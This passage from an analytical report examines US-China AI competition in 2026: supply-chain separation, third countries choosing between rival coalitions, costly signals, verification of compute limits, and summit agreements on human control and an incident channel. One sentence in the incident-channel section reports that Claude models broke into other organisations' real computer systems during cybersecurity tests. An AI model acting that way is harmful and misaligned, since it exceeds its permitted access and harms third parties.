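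These restrictions visibly affected car factories but had much less effect on AI companies. A chip contains only traces of rare earths, and chipmakers can keep stocks of the materials they need. A longer stoppage could still affect AI through chipmaking machines, which use precision motors, and through the weapons that military AI is supposed to steer.

### How separate are the two countries now?

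Long-running figures on trade, investment and people show that the two countries have moved apart. They come from US trade statistics, the research firm Rhodium Group, the Institute of International Education and a count by WIRED of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference:

| Link | Earlier | More recent |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of US goods imports | About 22% (2017) | About 9% (2025) |
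| Chinese direct investment in the United States | About $46 billion (2016) | A few billion dollars in most years since 2018 |
| Chinese students at US universities | About 370,000 (2019–20) | About 266,000 (2024–25) |
| NeurIPS papers with authors at both American and Chinese institutions | About 3% (2024) | About 3% (2025) |

Trade between the United States and China has fallen less than it seems. China's exports to the United States dropped by about 20% in 2025, but its exports to the world rose by more than 5%. Some of the diverted exports went to countries such as Vietnam, where factories put Chinese parts into goods for American customers. The United States then depends on China indirectly, and that dependence is harder to see and no easier to end.

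**Investment** has separated the most, as both governments intended. Washington began blocking more Chinese purchases of American companies in the late 2010s. Since January 2025 it has also barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop certain advanced chips and AI systems. Chinese AI companies have other sources of money, including their own government, so the ban probably deprives them of contacts and advice more than funds.

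**Research and talent** have separated much less. Joint papers were never a large share of the total, but their share held steady in a year of tariffs and export bans. The Carnegie Endowment found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025. The fall in student numbers may matter more in the long run, because many of those researchers first came to the United States to study.

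Sanctions can also weaken the country that imposes them, because forbidding companies to deal with a rival can easily keep them out of meetings the rival attends. In a 2026 study, Chen and Xiao found that US sanctions on Huawei reduced American influence in a telecoms standards body. Companies in such bodies agree on technical rules so that one maker's phones will work with another's networks. A likely reason is that after Washington blacklisted Huawei in 2019, American companies weren't sure they could legally discuss technology in a meeting that Huawei attended. The Commerce Department changed its rules in 2020 to let them. Telecoms currently depends on shared standards more than AI does, so the same may not happen in AI.

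AI **models** may be the least separated part of all, since Chinese developers distil American models and most Americans can still download Chinese ones.

Each country still lacks something essential. China needs high-bandwidth memory and the most advanced lithography machines, and the United States needs refined rare earths, gallium and magnets. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a large stake in MP Materials, which owns the only big American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The deal committed actual money, unlike most of what Pax Silica has announced, but MP Materials doesn't expect its large new magnet factory to open until 2028.

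### The countries in between

Most countries can't build AI hardware or leading models themselves. Together, these countries have only about 10% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to a UN scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues cite. Almost all of them therefore depend on the United States, China or both.

The **Philippines** joined Pax Silica in April 2026. It has nickel, copper and cobalt, and its government hopes to attract factories rather than just export ore. The main project is a planned 4,000-acre industrial hub at New Clark City, north of Manila. Farmers' groups fear losing land to it, and others worry that it would become a target in a war. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people demonstrated against the hub around the time of the San Francisco signing.

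Sovereignty is another problem. In May Joshua Bingcang, who heads the Philippine agency in charge of the site, said the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that his government had refused. Helberg denied asking for immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors. Either way, the Philippines joined to be less dependent on China and now has to bargain over how much control to give the United States.

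Kazakhstan deals with both sides. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June 2026 and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. American officials had welcomed it as the coalition's first member in Central Asia and a source of critical minerals. Martina reports that its second signature caused alarm in Washington. Kazakhstan lies between Russia and China and sells to both, so it could hardly refuse to join a group that both belong to. Its minerals help protect it from expulsion, because Pax Silica would lose one of the suppliers it was set up to find.

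In September, Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, was still considering an invitation to join WAICO, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). Teo, the minister responsible, wants AI systems from different countries to work together, because conflicting standards would be hard on Singapore's companies. 商傳媒's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, quotes analysts for and against joining. Membership could give Singapore more say over AI rules and make it less dependent on the United States, but it could also bring American sanctions.

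Most of Singapore's neighbours have signed up to WAICO instead of Pax Silica. Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar were founding members, and Vietnam and Brunei signed two weeks later. Only Singapore and the Philippines had joined Pax Silica in the region.

Siding with Washington doesn't guarantee access to chips. The licence requirement of November 2026 covers three founders of WAICO (Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil) and Singapore, which signed the San Francisco Declaration the same month. American officials seem to have chosen these countries because Chinese companies might use the chips there, regardless of which group the governments had joined.

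For poorer countries the choice is often easier. Ethiopia joined WAICO to promote AI, digital transformation and technological cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). It had little to lose, since it wasn't a member of Pax Silica and buys few advanced chips. A long list of WAICO members therefore doesn't show that these countries have chosen China over the United States, because many had no other offer.

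### Insurance against coercion, or one less reason to hold back

The case for separation is that a country that depends on a rival can be coerced by it. China showed in 2025 that it could close foreign factories within weeks, and the United States has shown since 2022 that it can limit what Chinese companies build. Either government could find this alarming without believing in a race to AGI. A country that made its own magnets or chips would have less to fear from a rival and could stay calm in a dispute.

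The case against separate supply chains is that dependence also makes governments careful. Twice in 2025, the United States and China hurt each other with export rules, then pulled back within months because each wanted its supplies again. Without that dependence, they would not have had that reason to stop. China would also have less to lose from a war over Taiwan if it no longer needed anything made there.

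The same new factory can make restraint safer and racing more tempting, and the assurance game can include both effects. In the earlier example, a country should hold back if it saw at least a two-thirds chance that its rival would. That threshold falls to one-half if secure supplies make it less dangerous to hold back while the other races, raising the payoff for doing so from 0 to 1. But if secure supplies also mean that a racer need not fear being cut off, the payoffs might rise from 3 to 3.5 for racing alone and from 2 to 2.5 for mutual racing. The threshold would then be three-quarters, higher than at the start. These numbers are only illustrative.

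The years in which the two countries build separate supply chains may be riskier than the years after they finish. A chokepoint loses its value when the other side finds another supplier, so a government that expects this has a reason to use its power before then. China's hold over magnets will probably weaken after 2028 if the new American plants work. American control over chips will also weaken if Huawei and its suppliers catch up, though that looks further off.

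A country that uses a chokepoint also loses it sooner. China's 2025 restrictions led other governments to pay for mines and refineries, just as American chip controls led Chinese companies to try Huawei's chips. Each government could therefore keep its power longer by threatening less.

Stockpiles and second suppliers make a country safer without making its rival much weaker. According to Martina, the draft letter has a different aim, which is to deny China the resources it needs for advanced AI. Chinese officials have good reason to treat that as an attack. The insurance argument doesn't justify it, since a new refinery in Kazakhstan would protect American manufacturers whether or not Kazakhstan also belonged to WAICO.

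## Can the two governments talk the race down?

A secure supply of chips or magnets makes a country less afraid of its rival but gives it no reason to trust that rival. Trust decides the outcome of an assurance game, in which each side would rather hold back but fears being the only one to do so. American and Chinese officials have met to discuss AI since 2024, but their talks can reduce that fear only if each government can tell an honest promise from a dishonest one.

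### Signals that a liar wouldn't send

The political scientist Andrew Kydd explained in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) why promises of restraint are hard to trust. A government that wants mutual restraint will promise to hold back, but so will one that wants to win, because it gains if its rival relaxes. Kydd's answer is the costly signal, a step that a trustworthy government would take but one bent on winning would not.

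A sacrifice is convincing only if it would hurt a dishonest country more than an honest one. In the payoffs used earlier, each country gets 2 if both race and 4 if both hold back. A country that would rather win gets 5 from racing alone. Suppose both will race unless one sends a signal that persuades the other to hold back. An honest country gains 2 from being believed, while a dishonest one gains 3. If sending the signal lowers either country's payoff by 2.5, only the dishonest country will send it. A useful signal therefore has to lower an honest country's payoff by less than 2 and a dishonest one's by more than 3, which usually means giving up something valuable mainly for winning.

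Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. Soviet leaders had called for peace for decades without convincing the West. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government that meant to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks. Kydd argues that steps like this one persuaded Western leaders.

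How much a signal should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely an honest government is to send it than a dishonest one. Suppose American officials see a 50% chance that China would hold back. If 95% of honest governments call for cooperation, and 90% of dishonest ones do too, the call should raise their estimate only to 51%. Now suppose 90% of honest governments would open their data centres to foreign inspectors, but only 20% of dishonest ones would. An invitation to inspect should raise the estimate to 82%, well above the two thirds required in the earlier example. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why one inspection could persuade officials more than many speeches.

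The most convincing signal in AI would probably be to leave computing power unused, for example by capping the size of training runs and letting the other side check. The United States could send this signal more easily than China because it has far more computing power to give up. China would give up nothing by accepting a cap higher than it could reach anyway, so its acceptance would not be evidence of restraint.

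A step that requires sacrifice also fails to reassure a rival who can explain it some other way. China has turned away most of the H200 chips it could have bought, which a government rushing to build AGI would be unlikely to do. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China wasn't ordering the chips because it wanted to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was probably right, so the refusal did little to calm Washington.

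### What inspectors could count

Governments that don't trust each other can still agree to limit weapons if they can check on each other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile silos and submarine launch tubes, partly because each side's satellites could count them. The same year they signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and the Soviet Union then ran a huge secret germ-weapons programme.

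AI chips are more like silos because they are physical objects, and they come from a handful of factories. A frontier model needs thousands of them, in buildings with a large power supply and cooling equipment that satellites can see. But satellites give only a rough count. Epoch AI's highest estimate for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia was about four times its lowest. Inspectors inside the building could count the chips much more accurately.

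The two governments would still need to know what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that each chip occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a log of the whole training run, and inspectors could later rerun parts of the run to check that they produce the recorded fingerprints. If they didn't, the developer had trained something it hadn't declared. Governments would also have to track chip sales, so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock.

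That last condition is already hard to meet, because nobody knows even roughly how many chips smugglers have brought into China. Inspectors could probably catch a training run on the scale of the largest American data centres, but they could easily miss one the size of DeepSeek's, which took only about 2,000 chips. Any fixed limit also becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

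Software is much harder to check. Someone can copy a finished model onto a few drives and carry them out of the building. A drone that can't fire without a person's approval may need only an update to remove that limit, so an inspection could be out of date within hours. An army would also have good reason to refuse the inspection, since anyone who can read the drone's code can look for ways to defeat it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is so rare because an inspection thorough enough to prove that a state is keeping its word often reveals enough to help an enemy attack it.

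### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to them. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement and didn't meet again in that format under Biden.

That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement, so neither could easily deny having agreed to it. But it probably only confirmed what they were already doing. The United States had made the same commitment in 2022, and no leader has much reason to want a machine that could start a nuclear war without permission. Neither government can check the other's command system.

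Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed no agreement, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Officials returned to the subject in trade consultations on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) used standard diplomatic language, describing the exchanges as candid and constructive.

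On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this "is China's position also" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi seemed to disagree in his public remarks that day, saying that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)).

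They did agree to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November, and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The article reported no major breakthroughs but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

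The two governments didn't even use the same name for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI in general. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence", so Beijing doesn't seem to have adopted the new name.

The incident channel is the more practical of the two agreements. Anthropic said on September 9 that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests, as Chen notes. If an American model did this to a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick message could prevent that. Bessent said the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

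But a government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. The message would need supporting evidence, such as the model's activity logs, and it isn't clear that either side would share them. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each government would have to report. Nearly two months later, the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

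An incident channel also works only if both governments answer it. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing had cut off several military channels the year before in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. China has thus withheld contact when relations were bad, which is when an incident channel would be most useful.

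Both governments welcomed the dialogue but described it differently. Beijing called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Michael Kratsios of the White House said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

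### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, during a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, three days after Washington announced its new limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. The meeting was warm nonetheless. Xi had greeted Trump at the airport, which he hadn't done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

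The two governments give different accounts of what they agreed about AI. The American account comes from interviews that Trump gave to NBC and Bessent gave to CNBC. China's state news agency published the Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026).

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Trump said that both leaders favoured at least minimal ones. | Xi urged both countries to coordinate against AI's security risks. No mention of agreed guardrails. |
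| Military decisions | Bessent said that both leaders agreed humans must be involved. | Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. No mention of military decisions. |

The two accounts don't contradict each other. Xi's call for human control could easily cover weapons, and he may well have agreed when Trump applied it to them. But the American account describes an agreement, while the Chinese account describes a request from Xi. China's Foreign Ministry didn't describe any specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In Lima, both governments had published the same sentence. The Shenzhen understanding covers many more weapons, but each government could later deny that it meant what the other thought.

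The American version is vague as well. Trump said that he and Xi hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent gave two very different rules in a single sentence, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI shouldn't act alone in "major military actions". The first rule would require a person to be involved each time a drone picked a target, but under the second an officer could still approve an attack once and let a thousand drones choose the targets. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

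The United States may not have to change anything to comply with the Shenzhen formula. A Pentagon directive from 2023 already required commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A state that meant to win a war with faster machines could agree to the formula without changing its plans, so by Kydd's standard agreeing to it is a weak signal.

At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He could still want a private understanding with Xi, and a deal between the two countries with the best models might do more than a treaty signed by a hundred. But Trump objected to the rules themselves as well as to who would write them. Xi had called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards. Stan reports that the American government had asked the G20, a group of large economies, not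 to govern AI at all.

Chinese officials therefore had a friendly but non-binding conversation and faced a new, legally binding restriction in the same week. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said that American companies staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne.

### The September call to slow down

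The argument over slowing AI in September 2026 is a good test of whether fear of China was keeping Americans from slowing down. Companies had just disclosed several alarming results. OpenAI said on September 1 that its GPT-6 Astra had reached its own "critical" level of hacking ability, and on September 9 Anthropic reported break-ins by its models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was talking about a near-term danger when he called for a slower pace on September 12.

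Trump replied that America was ahead of China and should stay there, and that the critics' warnings would not come true. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, took the danger more seriously. Chen reports that he agreed guardrails were needed to stop AI from running out of control, but said Congress wouldn't lead on regulating AI safety and warned that losing America's edge to China would be a "national security threat".

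Neither Trump nor Johnson proposed in his reply to ask China whether it would slow down too, though that was the obvious next step if China was the real obstacle to slowing down. Trump had little reason to propose it, since he dismissed the danger. His remark that whoever wins AI wins also suggests that he might have wanted to race even if China had promised to stop.

Amodei took the fear of China seriously, so he said that democracies should slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead. That doesn't allow much time. Suppose the lead is three months, about the gap between public models in December, and Chinese companies keep up their pace. American companies could stop for three months, or work at half speed for six, before the lead was gone. They might get a little longer, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would have fewer new ones to learn from.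 To slow down for years, they would need China to slow down as well.

But China had little reason to accept a slowdown on these terms. A government bent on winning would also propose a slowdown that kept it ahead, so the proposal couldn't reassure Beijing. The scholar Xin Qiang told the state-run Global Times that Americans feared slowing down because China might then catch up faster. He thought American policy was putting the containment of China ahead of safety. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, said the United States would not hold back China's progress and that countries shouldn't use AI to preserve their technological lead or contain competitors.

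These are fair criticisms of Amodei's terms, but Xin and Ma didn't suggest better ones. Nor did China's Foreign Ministry, which condemned the "fear-mongering" without offering to slow Chinese companies if American ones did the same. Commentators in a state-run newspaper may not have been free to make such an offer. Still, neither government publicly tested whether the other would accept a joint slowdown.

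The warnings may have had some effect. Less than two weeks after Amodei's call, Trump and Xi addressed the executives' fears together for the first time, and their governments agreed on the incident channel. Officials had been working on the channel before the summit, so nobody can say how much the September debate contributed. The channel does not require either country to slow its AI development.

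### Who gains from a delay?

Americans who distrust talks say talks buy time for the weaker side. Huawei is years behind Nvidia, so China benefits if Washington delays a restriction or slows its own companies while negotiators meet. The Trump administration reportedly held back export controls in 2025 while it bargained over tariffs, which gives this argument some support. But the timing of the November chip rule shows that by then talks weren't stopping Washington from tightening its controls.

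Xin worries instead that rules on AI would lock in America's lead. Which side gains depends on what the two governments agree to stop. If both paused the training of new models but kept building chips, China could use the time to catch up in hardware. If both froze their computing power at its present level, the United States would keep most of the world's supply while the freeze lasted.

In 1922 the naval powers limited their battleships by treaty, and Japan accepted three tons for every five allowed to Britain and the United States. The treaty stopped a race to build battleships for more than a decade, and the powers scrapped many ships they already had. But Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. A limit on AI could end the same way if China thought it made Chinese inferiority permanent. Even so, ten calmer years would be very valuable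 if researchers used them to make AI safer.

The other common objection is that nobody can verify the promises, which is largely true of promises to keep weapons under human control. But some agreements work without inspectors because neither side gains by cheating. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to stop their ships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea. Neither wanted a collision, so both mostly kept to the rules, and officers met every year to go over the incidents that did happen. The AI channel could work the same way. So could Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models before release, because Americans are also safer if China gets better at spotting a model that might escape its developers' control.

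Restraint in war is different because an army that lets its machines fire without waiting for a person may beat one that doesn't. Each side would be tempted to cheat and would suspect the other of cheating. Limits on large training runs create a similar temptation, but inspectors could at least look for the chips. That makes computing power the better subject for a serious agreement, even though the two leaders have found it easier to talk about human control.

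### Deals that changed behaviour

The 2025 exchange of magnets for chip-design software shows what a more effective agreement looks like. The two governments didn't have to trust each other very much, because manufacturers knew within weeks whether the shipments had arrived, and either government could have gone back on its side of the bargain if the other cheated.

The AI agreements have mostly changed what the leaders say. The talks in Geneva produced no public results. The promises made in Lima and Shenzhen seem to fit what both governments were already doing. Only the incident channel and the dialogue require officials to do something new, and by late November neither government had published rules for using the channel. The channel and the dialogue may still be worth having, because officials who already know each other will deal with an emergency more easily.

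George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that the two sides might start with an easy subject, such as farm trade, to "build more mutual trust". That could help negotiators get used to working together. But Washington would learn little about China's plans for AI from a farm deal, because China would be glad to buy soybeans even if it were bent on winning the AI race.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. There they could improve on the Shenzhen meeting by publishing the same sentence about military AI and defining a "major" military action, neither of which requires inspectors. If they can't agree on the wording, each government will at least learn that the other didn't mean what it seemed to mean in November.
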